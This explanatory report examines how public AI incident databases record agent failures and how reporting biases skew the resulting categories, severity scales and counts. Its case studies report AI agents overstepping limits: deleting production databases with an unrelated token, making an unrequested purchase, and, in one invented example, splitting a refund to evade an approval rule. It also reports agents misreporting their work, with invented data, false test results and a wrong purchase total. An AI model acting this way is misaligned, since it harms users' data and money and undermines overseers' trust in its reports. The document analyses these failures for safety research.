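# Visibility and reporting biases in categories of AI agent harm drawn from incident reports

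## How public reports of agent failures are collected and turned into categories

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as running code, editing files or buying goods, with some independence from its user. Lists of the ways agents cause harm often start from public reports. Researchers collect news stories and complaints about agents that went wrong, sort them by what happened, and name each group. Designers and testers can then use the groups as a list of failures to guard against.

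A list of agent failures built from public reports will probably miss errors that nobody notices, even expensive ones. In one hypothetical case, an agent deletes a company's customer database. The website stops working, an engineer finds the command in the logs within an hour, and the founder posts about it by evening. In another, an agent asked to tidy a sales spreadsheet changes four figures out of several thousand. The totals still look plausible, so nobody rechecks them, and when the company orders too much stock in the spring, its managers blame the forecast. The spreadsheet error may well cost the company more than the deletion, but only the deletion is likely to appear on the list.

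### What counts as an incident

The altered spreadsheet is a silent harm, meaning one that gives the affected people no clear signal when it happens. They may discover it later or never. Whether a harm is silent depends on the signal, not the type of damage. If an agent deletes a backup, for example, the harm is silent until somebody needs the backup.

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a public collection run by a non-profit. Under its *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), an event is an incident if a source alleges that an AI system played a part in harm or near harm to people, property or the environment. The guide uses a separate label, "issue", for alleged harm that has "yet to occur or be detected", so undetected harm gets the same label as harm that has not happened. In practice, people submit general warnings and known weaknesses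 under this label, because they cannot report a particular event that nobody has noticed. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) calls its own incident definition "eventy" and reports that a backlog of material that did not fit the definition had built up within two years of the database's launch.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, defines incidents more narrowly. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* requires actual harm for an incident and calls an event that could plausibly lead to harm a "hazard". A narrowly avoided collision is therefore a hazard in the OECD's collection but an incident in the other.

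Many published agent failures are demonstrations by security researchers, so *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) separates demonstrated harm from realized harm, in which a real party suffered a real consequence. In July 2025, a coding agent on Replit, a platform for building software, reportedly deleted a live production database, which the paper classes as realized harm. A month earlier, researchers had shown that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, send out private data. The paper classes this case as demonstrated because no source documents harm to a customer. The rule is sound, but it depends on documentation, and the victims of a leak may have no evidence that it happened.

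The word "agent" is itself loosely defined. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) treats autonomy as a matter of degree, so its collection of 695 incidents includes ones involving chatbots and voice assistants as well as coding agents.

### How the databases fill up

Sean McGregor began work on the AI Incident Database in late 2018, modeling it on aviation's archive of past accidents. According to the database's own history, a research assistant found the first records by searching Google for keywords drawn from an initial set of links and reading the promising results on the first three pages. The same history includes advice to treat the contents as representative only of "public incidents".

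Outsiders now submit sources for editors to assess, mostly news articles, with some academic papers, court filings and social media posts. The guide by Atherton and McGregor gives editors five questions. Does the source describe a specific event? Can the editor identify an AI system? Did that system help cause the harm, in the sense that the harm would probably not have happened in much the same way without it? Was there harm, or a credible near miss? Does at least one source support the essentials? Editors normally reject benchmark failures, security demonstrations that nobody exploited, and errors that never left a private draft. They do not rule on whether each claim is true. A manager whose only evidence is an odd stock order would have difficulty getting a report accepted, because the editor must be able to identify an AI system.

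Most submissions to AIID come from a small number of people. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) report in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that AIID had received 5,866 submissions, of which 4,932 (84 per cent) came from 123 named contributors, an average of about 40 each. An unknown number of anonymous contributors sent the other 934. Most contributors submit articles they come across in their ordinary reading, although some run keyword alerts or use translation tools to search the foreign press. So a news editor has to decide to run a story, and then someone in a small group of volunteers has to notice it.

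Companies see far more of their own systems' failures than outsiders do, but they mostly don't contribute records of them. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) concedes that a shared system in which firms and governments contribute records has not developed as he hoped. He attributes this to legal risk, since a company's records of the harms its product caused may be used as evidence in lawsuits against it.

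Wang and colleagues counted 1,505 incidents in AIID as of 17 June 2026. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) had put the figure at just over 750. These counts measure what people submitted and editors accepted, so the total could have doubled because people sent in more articles, even if AI systems caused harm no more often than before.

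It is also hard to know what one record represents, since it may describe anything from a single unwanted purchase to harm across a whole population. AIID's editors attach every report about the same event to one incident, so a later lawsuit adds a report but doesn't change the incident count. But the boundaries of an event are not always clear. Paeth and colleagues discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false fraud accusations against many families. An editor could treat the scandal as one incident or treat each family's case as a separate incident. Paeth and colleagues also point out that when millions of people use the same language model, even a small error rate can affect thousands of them in nearly the same way.

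The AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incident and Controversy repository (AIAAIC) is larger, with 2,249 records on the same June day. It started in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI, according to OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, and later opened to the public. Its staff curate it by hand, but outsiders may submit cases. AIAAIC says on its submission form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, that it is particularly interested in demonstrable harm and in cases where secrecy about a system fed a public backlash. Including controversies widens the scope beyond proven harm but does little to capture harm that draws no public attention, because people must already be arguing about a case for it to count as a controversy.

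The OECD uses software to fill its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). A news platform called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event into clusters. AIM takes the clusters with AI-related tags, about 1,000 a day. A small language model discards those that appear irrelevant, and a larger model labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated events. The models then classify the individual articles, and if the results differ from the cluster's label, AIM uses the most common label among the articles. Another model uses three articles from prominent outlets to write a title and summary and fill in fields such as harm type and severity. Finally, the software finds the ten most similar existing summaries, and a model checks whether the new event belongs with any of them. The OECD reports that this process identifies around 10 incidents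 and hazards a day in one passage and 30 in another.

In 2026, Mengesha and colleagues counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in AIM. AIM is larger than the hand-edited collections partly because it adds articles to an event for only four days. Suppose the founder posts about the deleted database on a Monday, newspapers cover it until Thursday, and a customer sues two weeks later. The article about the lawsuit arrives too late, and the OECD warns that the software is likely to file such articles as separate events, which would turn one deletion into two records. The comparison with earlier summaries should catch some of these duplicates, but many get through. When Mengesha and colleagues searched AIM for American cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, they found 77 matches for 2025. After they removed duplicates and articles about general trends, three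 individual cases remained. AIM can therefore count a failure several times if it stays in the news for months, but it doesn't count the altered spreadsheet at all.

### From records to categories

An incident-derived category is a type of failure that researchers define by grouping incident records rather than by listing possible harms in advance. Three invented records illustrate the procedure.

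A clinic asks its scheduling agent to cancel one double booking. The agent cancels every appointment on Thursday and texts the patients, and the local paper runs the story. A coding agent is asked to delete some test files but also deletes a folder of live customer records, and the owner posts about it. A shopping agent is asked to compare printer prices but buys a printer, and the user sees the charge and writes to a consumer columnist.

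1. Retrieve. The researchers search the databases for likely records. Titles do not always mention an agent, so Wang and colleagues also searched by product name and by the databases' own tags. If the local paper had called the clinic's agent "the booking system", a search for the word "agent" would miss it.

2. Screen. They read the underlying sources and drop whatever falls outside their question, such as marketing claims or laboratory demonstrations. All three records stay in.

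3. Describe. They write a line on what went wrong in each: the agent cancelled appointments nobody had asked it to cancel; it deleted files outside the ones named; it paid when the user had only asked it to look.

4. Group. The clinic and the customer folder look alike, since both agents did the right kind of thing to too many things. The printer stands apart.

5. Define. The researchers write rules that a stranger could apply. "Excess scope" might mean that the agent takes the requested kind of action on items the request did not cover. "Unrequested action" might mean that it takes a kind of action the request did not include.

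6. Recode. They go back over the records with the definitions in hand, ideally with two people working separately and comparing results. Trouble appears at once. Nobody asked the clinic's agent to text the patients, so the clinic may belong in both groups. The researchers must either allow a record two categories or rewrite the definition to exempt steps that normally accompany an action. This can take a while: Wang and colleagues went through more than sixteen rounds before their definitions settled.

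7. Count. If a record may carry only one category, excess scope has two cases and unrequested action has one. If records may carry several, each category has two.

The same records could have been grouped differently. Someone interested in consequences would have sorted the three stories into disrupted service, lost data and lost money. Wang and colleagues grouped their incidents by what broke down between the agent and the people around it. For *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026), two researchers coded 150 failures from software projects' public issue trackers and companies' anonymized reports, then merged their codes into 23 failure modes according to the boundary between components where each failure began. Both approaches are reasonable, but they would produce different lists even from the same incidents.

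The missing record of the spreadsheet case is more worrying because it removes a whole type of failure from the list, rather than only lowering a count. The agent took the requested kind of action on the requested file but got some of it wrong, which fits neither definition, so the researchers would have needed a third category if a record had existed. Researchers commonly stop when further records yield no new categories, a point they call saturation, but more records from the same newspapers would not include the spreadsheet case.

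### Existence, frequency and severity

People put the finished categories to three uses, and the evidence each use needs is different.

Showing that a kind of harm exists requires the least evidence. One well-documented case of an agent buying something unasked proves that agents can do this, but an incident record may contain only an allegation, so somebody has to check the sources. A lack of records does not show that a type of harm is impossible, because it may be rare or may go unnoticed or unreported.

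Estimating how common a harm is takes more than counting reports. Mengesha and colleagues argue that a raw count combines how readily people notice and report the harm, how much the systems are used, and how often a given amount of use ends in harm. They call the amount of use exposure. Calculating a rate requires dividing by exposure, which none of the three databases provides. Reporting also varies, because an event must pass six filters, from detection to the database's own scope, before it becomes a record.

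MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to sort AIID's records into ready-made categories. Systems for generating video, voice or images account for around half of the reported incidents. That share is not a reliable measure of how much of AI's harm they cause, since many fake videos are made to be seen by as many people as possible and so are more likely to be reported. MIT warns of sampling bias. Such counts are safer to use as a measure of press coverage, which news databases do capture. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD paper, does this by sorting AIM's material into 14 themes and following each theme's share of coverage.

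The records describe severity only as it was known when the article went to press, and only for cases bad enough to attract an article. AIID's editors also exclude ordinary friction. An agent that buys the wrong pens and gets a refund the same afternoon leaves no record, so the unwanted purchases in a database will tend to be worse than unwanted purchases in general. The tracker's severity ratings, which cover ten categories of harm, are affected by this selection and by any detail the original reporter left out. This evidence is enough to rank categories by their worst recorded case, which would put the deleted customer records above the printer. Ranking them by total harm would mean multiplying severity by frequency, which can't be calculated without the missing denominator.

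## How unequal chances of being reported distort categories

To enter a database, an event must pass a series of reporting filters, and its inclusion probability is the chance that it passes all of them. Mengesha and colleagues list six filters. Someone must be able to detect the harm, recognize it as an AI failure, and make a record that survives. The record must then reach a person who reports it, a database must collect the report, and the report must fit the database's definition of an incident.

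Mengesha and colleagues argue that biases at these stages "compound multiplicatively", and they describe the kinds of event that have a high, moderate or low probability of inclusion. Their example of a low-probability event is a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalizes people from certain postcodes. No applicant can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model before anyone identifies the pattern. The account is plausible, but they did not measure any of the probabilities.

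### Five failures at six filters

This comparison adds two more invented cases to the three agent failures already described: the deleted customer database, the printer that a shopping agent bought unasked, and the four altered figures in the sales spreadsheet. In the first new case, a support agent leaks private information by pasting a customer's home address into a document that outside contractors can open. In the second, a refunds agent needs a manager's approval for anything above $500, so it splits a $900 refund into two payments of $450, and nobody notices the breach of policy.

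The five cases probably differ most in how easily they are detected. The deletion takes down the website, and the printer shows up on a card statement and is then delivered. The altered figures look like any other figures, the customer whose address leaked notices nothing missing, and the split refund leaves the books balanced. In *Compound AI System Reliability*, crashes took 12 minutes on average to detect and silent failures took 4.2 days. The paper included only incidents that had a documented root cause and had either visibly affected users or alerted the engineer on call. This excludes failures that nobody noticed, so the true gap is probably wider.

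The engineer who finds the agent's delete command in the log can easily attribute the harm to the agent, and so can the shopper, who knows an agent was doing the shopping. The overstocked company, however, blames its forecast. If the customer whose address leaked starts getting strange letters, she has dozens of companies to suspect. The split refund may carry the name of the employee whose account the agent was using, so an auditor who finds it might reprimand the employee.

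The third filter is whether a record exists and survives. In the printer case, the shop and the bank keep records that the agent cannot alter. A deletion usually leaves a log and an engineer's write-up, although a thorough deletion can also erase the log. Corruption often destroys its own evidence, since the correct figures survive only if somebody kept an earlier version of the file. Evidence of the leak depends on whether the document system logs who opened the page and how long it keeps the logs. The refund system has a complete record of two permitted payments, but nothing in it marks them as a breach.

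Disclosure depends on who holds the record and what they would lose by publishing it. The founder and the shopper were harmed and have a good story to tell. The overstocked company would have to admit that it cannot trust its own spreadsheets. The leak may be more likely to be disclosed than the corruption, because privacy law in many countries requires companies to notify people about some leaks. The split refund has no outside victim and will probably go no further than an internal memo.

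Laws about AI incidents do little to change this. Mengesha and colleagues note that reports of serious incidents under the EU's AI Act go to authorities that have no mandate to publish them, and that California's law for developers of the most advanced models doesn't require public disclosure either. Companies seldom give their own account, even after an incident becomes public. AIID has tagged official responses from developers and deployers since 2023, and *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) reports that only 5.8 per cent of new incidents have one.

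A published story still has to reach an incident database. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares AI incidents with the risks that listed companies disclose, warns that databases built on media coverage over-represent large, English-speaking AI actors. A founder who lost a database to a famous coding agent is therefore more likely to be recorded than one who used a local product in Jakarta. The printer's chances depend on how many people read the consumer columnist. If the corruption, the leak or the split refund ever becomes public, it may be through a court filing, a data-breach notice or an auditor's report. Volunteers who browse the news are less likely to see these documents, which may not mention AI at all.

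The last test is whether each incident falls within scope. The deletion easily qualifies. The printer incident may be excluded as ordinary friction if the shop gave a prompt refund. The spreadsheet error qualifies once somebody can show the surplus stock and trace it to the agent. The leak qualifies if an editor counts the exposure itself as harm, rather than waiting for somebody to misuse the address. The split refund would probably be excluded because the customer was owed the $900 anyway, so it harmed nobody in particular.

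### From true frequencies to recorded shares

Suppose that category i makes up a true share fᵢ of all harmful events, and that each event in it has inclusion probability pᵢ. Its expected share of the records, rᵢ, is then

rᵢ = fᵢpᵢ / Σⱼ fⱼpⱼ

The sum over all categories equals the average inclusion probability of all events. A category's share of the database is therefore its share of all events multiplied by the ratio of its own inclusion probability to that average.

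Statisticians have long known that unequal chances of being recorded distort data. Rao (1984), in *Weighted Distributions Arising Out of Methods of Ascertainment*, traces the idea to a 1934 paper by R. A. Fisher and describes the general case, in which an event's chance of being recorded depends on its features, such as its "conspicuousness". Efromovich (2004), in *Density Estimation for Biased Data*, mentions aerial surveys of wildlife, where the same problem is called visibility bias.

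An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Imagine 10,000 harmful events in a year, of three kinds.

| | Deletions | Unwanted purchases | Silent corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events | 100 | 900 | 9,000 |
| Share of events | 1% | 9% | 90% |
| Inclusion probability | 5% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Expected records | 5 | 9 | 0.9 |
| Share of records | 34% | 60% | 6% |

Corruption makes up 90 per cent of the events but 6 per cent of the records, while deletions make up 1 per cent of the events and a third of the records.

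An inclusion probability of 0.01 per cent can result from unremarkable guesses about each filter. Suppose people detect one corruption in ten and trace a fifth of those to the agent, and half of the traced cases leave a record that survives. People disclose 2 per cent of the surviving records, databases pick up half of those disclosures, and everything they pick up fits their scope. The product is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.0001, or 0.01 per cent. Each factor is the probability that an event passes one filter, given that it has passed all the earlier ones.

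Suppose the last three filters are as strict for purchases as for corruptions, but the shopper always notices the charge, blames the agent and has a receipt. The product for purchases is then 0.02 × 0.5 × 1, or 1 per cent. So the hundredfold difference between purchases and corruptions can arise before anyone decides whether to talk to a journalist.

The number of records can also vary a good deal by chance around the average of 0.9. If the corruptions are independent, the chance that all 9,000 stay out of the database is 0.9999^9,000, or about 41 per cent. The chance of three or more records is about 6 per cent. Three is a reasonable threshold because researchers need a few similar cases before they see a pattern. In *Compound AI System Reliability*, the eight rarest of the 23 failure modes have 24 incidents between them, an average of three each.

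Real corruptions may well not be independent. If one faulty update altered all 9,000 files, a single discovery could expose them all, and editors might record them as one incident. The chance of no record could then be much higher than 41 per cent, offset by a small chance of a very prominent record.

The size of the error depends heavily on the guessed factors. Doubling each of the five factors that are below 1 raises the inclusion probability for corruption to 0.32 per cent, which would give about 29 records and make corruption the largest category in the database. Halving them all gives about 0.03 records. Even with the doubled factors, corruption makes up 67 per cent of the records but 90 per cent of the events, so it is under-represented across this whole range.

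For one type of harm, a published estimate allows a rough check on how many cases are recorded. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that American users had about 2.4 million conversations in 2024 in which a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. AIID held two matching incidents for that year. The estimate rests largely on extending OpenAI's figures to other companies' chatbots, so it could be far off. But even if it is a hundred times too high, fewer than one in ten thousand of these conversations was recorded in AIID.

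### What happens to the list of categories

The table shows that the recorded shares are wrong. They can also change when the agents have not, because inclusion probabilities drift. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, describes two opposing pressures on AIID. Public attention to AI brings in more reports, but each incident attracts less coverage as AI becomes routine. The paper suggests that the second pressure probably dominates heavily. Suppose unwanted purchases double from 900 to 1,800 a year, while their inclusion probability drops from 1 per cent to 0.25 per cent because such purchases are no longer news. The expected number of records falls from 9 to 4.5, and a reader could easily conclude that developers had halved the problem.

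Other categories are missing altogether. Rao describes an old version of this problem in genetics. Two parents who both carry the gene for albinism may have only unaffected children, so a study that finds families through affected children cannot count them. Statisticians can correct for the missing families because the laws of inheritance give the probability that two carriers have no affected child, but no comparable law gives the probability that an agent's error leaves no trace.

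Checking more records from the same source does not solve this problem. Wang and colleagues tested their 12 failure modes on a random sample of 280 database records that their search had passed over. They found 23 relevant incidents, all of which fitted the existing modes. This is good evidence that the search missed nothing important in the databases, but they acknowledge that the check cannot account for incidents that never became public. None of their 695 incidents involved agents acting for parties with conflicting interests, which they call the situation "most likely to require a mode we do not have".

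When a type of harm has only one or two records, researchers may merge it into a similar category. They would probably group a single corruption record with the five deletions under a heading such as "data loss". A team that reads this heading and buys nightly backups would be protected against deletion but not against corruption, because the backups copy altered figures along with the correct ones.

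Wang and colleagues split a mode in two when its incidents differed in what the user could have done, but they could only see such differences where they had incidents to compare. Users took part in every step in 65 per cent of the cases, and Wang and colleagues concede that a collection weighted toward more autonomous agents might have "divided the space differently". One of their modes, "failure goes undetected", has 152 incidents, so silent failures can enter the databases if somebody finds them later. But the mode is broad enough to include both invented references in a consultancy's report and a security check that let in the people it should have blocked. Their common feature is that nobody noticed in time, which gives a designer little idea of what to inspect.

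Selection effects distort severity within each category. Rao gives the example of estimating family size by asking schoolchildren. A family with six children at school has six chances of entering the survey and a childless couple has none, so the average comes out too high. Incident records overstate the average loss in a similar way if expensive failures are more likely to make the news. Suppose that 90 of every 100 unwanted purchases cost $20 and the other 10 cost $2,000, and that the chance of a record is proportional to the cost. The true average is $218, but about 92 per cent of the recorded purchases would be $2,000 ones, and the recorded average would be about $1,837.

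Anyone who builds a severity scale from such records will fit it to dramatic cases. The lowest level will be the least serious event that the press covered, and the scale will have no examples of harms that build up slowly. In the chatbot comparison, both of the 2024 matches in AIID were suicides, so a scale based on those two records would have only one level.

Reporting also affects which causes of an incident become known. When an agent wipes a database, it issues the command, but somebody had given it a credential with the power to delete and had stored the backups within reach of the same credential. Reports are more likely to quote the agent's strange behavior than to describe a permission setting, which is dull to readers and embarrassing to the company. Some of these details are still reported. Wang and colleagues include a deletion in which a token for managing web domains also carried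 authority over live data, and an outage in which an agent inherited an engineer's access and so was not held to a rule requiring two people to sign off. If the stories had left those facts out, both cases might have been categorized as an agent exceeding its instructions.

The databases often have no fields for such facts. According to Wang and colleagues, neither AIID nor AIAAIC records whether an approval step existed or whether anyone could undo the action. Kumar and colleagues report that AIID has optional fields for autonomy and causes, but that AIAAIC, the OECD's monitor and MIT's tracker do not explicitly code how the agent failed. The resulting labels can give very little detail. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) cites an incident in which a chatbot made offensive remarks about minority groups, and the listed cause was "distributional bias".

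Richards and colleagues give an example of what a fuller investigation can reveal. After a self-driving car killed a pedestrian for the first time, regulators published detailed findings. Macrae used these findings and press reports to identify 24 sources of risk, including organizational and cultural ones. Someone working only from a short news story about the crash might have identified only the car as a cause.

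### Whether severe events deserve the extra weight

A defender of press-based lists could reply that the skew is useful. On this view, people report deletions more often than altered figures because deletions do more harm, so a list that over-represents deletions helps designers focus on the worst harms.

This works only if the probability of inclusion rises in proportion to severity. In the invented example, a deletion is 500 times as likely as a corruption to become a record, so the average deletion would have to do 500 times as much damage as the average corruption. Suppose instead that the average deletion costs $50,000, the average purchase $100 and the average corruption $1,000. Deletions then cost $5 million in total, purchases $90,000 and corruptions $9 million. Corruptions account for 64 per cent of the losses but 6 per cent of the records, while purchases account for less than 1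 per cent of the losses but 60 per cent of the records. Deletions, by coincidence, account for similar shares of losses (35 per cent) and records (34 per cent).

Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) provides better evidence on how closely news coverage follows severity. It compared 15 causes of death in the United States in 2023 with their coverage in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and Fox News. Heart disease and cancer caused 56 per cent of the deaths and received 7 per cent of the coverage. In the *New York Times*, homicide's share of coverage was 43 times its share of deaths. For terrorism, which killed 16 people that year, it was more than 18,000 times.

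Every event in that comparison is a death, so the severity of the outcome cannot explain much of the gap. Murder victims are usually younger, and terrorism frightens people who were nowhere near it, but these differences would have to be implausibly large to justify such ratios. Our World in Data offers novelty as one explanation, since nearly 2,000 Americans die of heart disease every day and the headline would never change. Altered spreadsheets also lack novelty, and nobody sees them.

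The defence is still partly valid. A small company that a single deletion could bankrupt is right to guard against deletion first, even if corruption costs the economy more. To that extent, the defence justifies tolerating wrong shares, but not a missing or merged category, because a harm can be both silent and serious, and may grow more serious the longer it goes unnoticed. The defence does not help with severity scales, because it assumes that the recorded cases show how severe each kind of harm is. It is also irrelevant to whether the agent or the permissions were to blame.

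### Whether a taxonomy can do without frequencies

Researchers who build these lists usually defend them differently, arguing that a taxonomy is meant to name types of failure, not to show how common they are. Wang and colleagues state that their counts describe the documented record and that they draw no inference from differences in size. This position has a respectable precedent in aviation. Kumar and colleagues note that NASA says the reports in its voluntary reporting system cannot be used to estimate total frequency or a stable trend.

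The defence resolves the problem of distorted shares if everyone keeps to it, but not everyone does. *The CASE Framework* (2026) assigned each of 62 agent incidents to one primary layer of a control scheme for businesses and published the share in each layer. *Compound AI System Reliability* gives percentages for its categories and reports that the most common are retrieval failures, in which a system fetches the wrong documents. That is true of its 150 incidents, but a team deciding what to test first will be tempted to read it as true of AI systems in general.

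Even Wang and colleagues, who repeat that they infer nothing about prevalence, come close to doing so. They observe that 54 of the 60 incidents in which users saw a problem but had no time to stop it involved highly autonomous agents, and add that the direction fits the mechanism they propose. It may fit, but selective reporting could also help produce this pattern, because an agent that wrecks something in seconds makes a better story than one that a user stopped in time.

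Removing the percentages does not correct the other distortions. Designers still use a list without numbers to decide which failures to look for, so a missing category misleads them just as much as it would in a list with numbers. Merged categories still lead them to the wrong safeguard, severity scales still rest on the dramatic cases, and an agent still gets blamed for a badly set permission. The counts also shape the categories before anyone publishes them, because researchers name the patterns they see often enough to recognize. In the invented example, there is only about a 6 per cent chance that 9,000 corruptions leave researchers at least three records to compare.

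## What made well-known agent failures visible

A public report of an agent failure usually contains clues about how the failure became public. A reader can often tell who or what first noticed the problem (the discovery channel) and how long it had gone unnoticed (the silent period). The report may also show what links the harm to the agent and what the people who reported it stood to gain or lose. Reading seven well-known cases for these clues shows how some failures get past the six filters between a harmful event and a database record.

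### Failures that users noticed almost at once

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, spent several days building an app with Replit's coding agent and posted about it as he went. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) recounts those posts. On 17 July he called Replit the most addictive app he had used since childhood. The next day he complained that it was inventing data and misreporting its own tests, and then he found his database gone. His first post about the loss asked whether Replit had deleted it since his last session, so the loss probably went unnoticed for no longer than the gap between two sessions. According to the agent's replies, recovery was impossible, but on 19 July Lemkin reported that restoring an earlier version had worked.

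Fortune (2025) reported that the deletion wiped data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Heise's German report *Artificial intelligence* adds that the data were real but the app was a demonstration, and that Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work.

The best evidence that the agent was responsible comes from Replit, which had little to gain from wrongly blaming its own product. According to NDTV (2025), its chief executive, Amjad Masad, posted on 20 July that the agent had deleted data from the production database, and promised a refund and a postmortem. Lemkin had lost time and money, but he also had an audience of software founders, for whom a deleted database was a more interesting story than a day of smooth progress.

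The same episode included less visible failures, such as a performance report from the agent that, according to heise, falsely showed almost all systems working. Lemkin caught this because he was checking the work closely. A less attentive user might have relied on the report and launched the app. AIID attached five reports to the incident, but the incident's title mentions only the destructive commands and the lost data.

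On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes booking software for car-rental firms. The agent ran in Cursor, a code editor, and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model. Jer Crane, the founder, described the events in a post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it had a problem with its credentials. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it also allowed the deletion of data at Railway, the company that hosted the database. The agent used it to delete a storage volume in nine seconds. Within ten minutes, Crane had publicly complained to Railway's chief executive.

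Crane published the command the agent had sent. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway published the same command in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* and confirmed that it came from an agent. Their agreement is strong evidence because they had opposing interests. Crane had angry customers, had contacted lawyers, and ended his post by inviting reporters to message him, while Abdelwahab ended his by recommending Railway's own tools for agents. They also disagreed about much else. For example, Crane wrote that every Railway token has full authority, and Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, though he conceded that Railway had not made the right choice obvious.

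Accounts differ on how much data PocketOS recovered, mainly because they were written at different times. When Crane posted, a little over 30 hours after the deletion, his newest usable backup was three months old and he was helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) quotes his 27 April update, which announced that Railway had recovered the data. Abdelwahab goes further, saying that the customer has "all their data" back. He also explains that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface, and that Railway keeps separate copies off site. Crane's update does not mention any remaining gaps, but the claim of a complete recovery rests on Railway's word.

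Some coverage of the PocketOS data loss never included the recovery. Techzine reported that PocketOS could not fully recover the past few months of data, and Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* described the loss without mentioning the recovery. A researcher rating severity from either article would record the loss of months of bookings, but the later accounts support recording a serious disruption that lasted about three days.

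Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) mentions the recovery, but it also reports that the agent misread a command to "clean up unused resources". No such command appears in Crane's post. If there was one, deletion was part of the task, and the category could change from unrequested action to excess scope.

The third loss was much smaller. For The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (2025), journalist Geoffrey Fowler asked OpenAI's Operator, an agent that works through a web browser, to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery. He had logged it in to grocery services that held his card details, and he walked away while it searched. A few minutes later, his card app alerted him to a purchase. Operator had bought eggs for $13.19, and a tip and fees brought the total to $31.43. OpenAI told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of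 its safeguards.

Operator reported the purchase afterwards, but the total it gave, $19.68, was $11.75 too low. Without the card record, Fowler would still have known about the eggs because they arrived at his door, but he might not have noticed the error in the total.

Fowler could report overpaying for eggs without anyone else's cooperation because he was both the victim and a reporter testing Operator to write about it. Most people with the same complaint would struggle to get a newspaper to cover it. OpenAI said it was examining why Operator "occasionally" fails to ask for confirmation, which suggests that the company knew of other cases, but it did not say how many.

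### Failures that outsiders found late

Lovable is a platform where people build apps by describing them to an AI. In February 2026, entrepreneur Taimur Khan examined an education app that Lovable had featured on its showcase page. According to The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days*, he found 16 vulnerabilities. The most severe was an access check written backwards, which admitted anonymous visitors and blocked people who had logged in. It exposed 18,697 user records, including 4,538 student accounts. TechRadar adds that strangers could also have deleted accounts and sent bulk emails.

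Khan reported the flaws to Lovable's support channel, which closed his ticket without a response. According to SC Media's *Lovable platform faces scrutiny over app vulnerabilities and data leak*, Lovable holds users responsible for fixing security problems before they publish. That position protects the company, but it leaves the affected students dependent on an app builder who may not know how to read the code.

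Wang and colleagues write that more than 170 applications shipped with the backwards check, but they seem to have merged two findings. The Next Web describes the check as a flaw in a single app and traces the number 170 to a May 2025 study of 1,645 Lovable apps. Glitchwire describes the flaw in that study as missing rules about which rows of a database each user may see. One app is enough to show that an agent-built access check can be backwards, but nobody has shown that 170 apps had this fault. About 10 per cent of the apps in the study lacked the database rules. That is a rate of flaws rather than of harm, since a flawed app may never attract an intruder.

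Wang and colleagues report that Microsoft Copilot kept returning stored content from repositories on the code-sharing site GitHub after their owners had made them private or deleted them. Keys, tokens and internal packages from more than 20,000 repositories could still be retrieved. An owner who checked the settings would have seen nothing wrong. The exposure began at a different time for each owner, and Wang and colleagues do not say how long it went unnoticed or who discovered it. Copilot's answers are direct evidence that it exposed the content, but not that anyone misused the keys.

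The consulting firm Deloitte charged an Australian government department A$440,000 for a report that contained invented academic references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment. An academic outside the firm found the errors after publication. The software had little autonomy, since it only produced text for people to review and deliver. The case shows how easily a wrong output can pass for a right one, but it is weak evidence about what agents do unsupervised. People also invent references, so the false ones don't prove that a machine wrote them. The attribution to AI depends on the firm's reported use of a set of tools built on OpenAI's GPT-4o model.

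### What an agent's "confession" proves

Crane asked the agent to explain the PocketOS deletion, and it replied with a list of the safety rules it had broken. Crane used the word "confessed" in his title, and Live Science based its headline on a line of the reply. Reading a delete command in a log takes some expertise, but a confession in plain English makes it easy to see that the agent was responsible. This makes the failure easier to blame on an AI system, and having something to quote makes it easier for an editor to publish. Silent failures seldom come with a confession, because somebody has to notice a problem before asking the agent to explain it.

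An agent's confession is weaker evidence of cause than it appears. A language model writes the explanation after the event, using the text available to it, which may include the commands it ran, the rules it received and the user's accusation. That text can be enough to reconstruct what happened, but it does not guarantee an accurate account of why the model chose one action over another. In the PocketOS case, other sources support the important facts. Railway confirmed the command, and Crane writes that the rules in the reply are consistent with Cursor's documentation and his own project's settings. Only the agent's text supports the claim that it guessed the deletion would affect nothing outside staging. In *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"*, The Verge warned readers to be cautious about details that the chatbot had reported itself.

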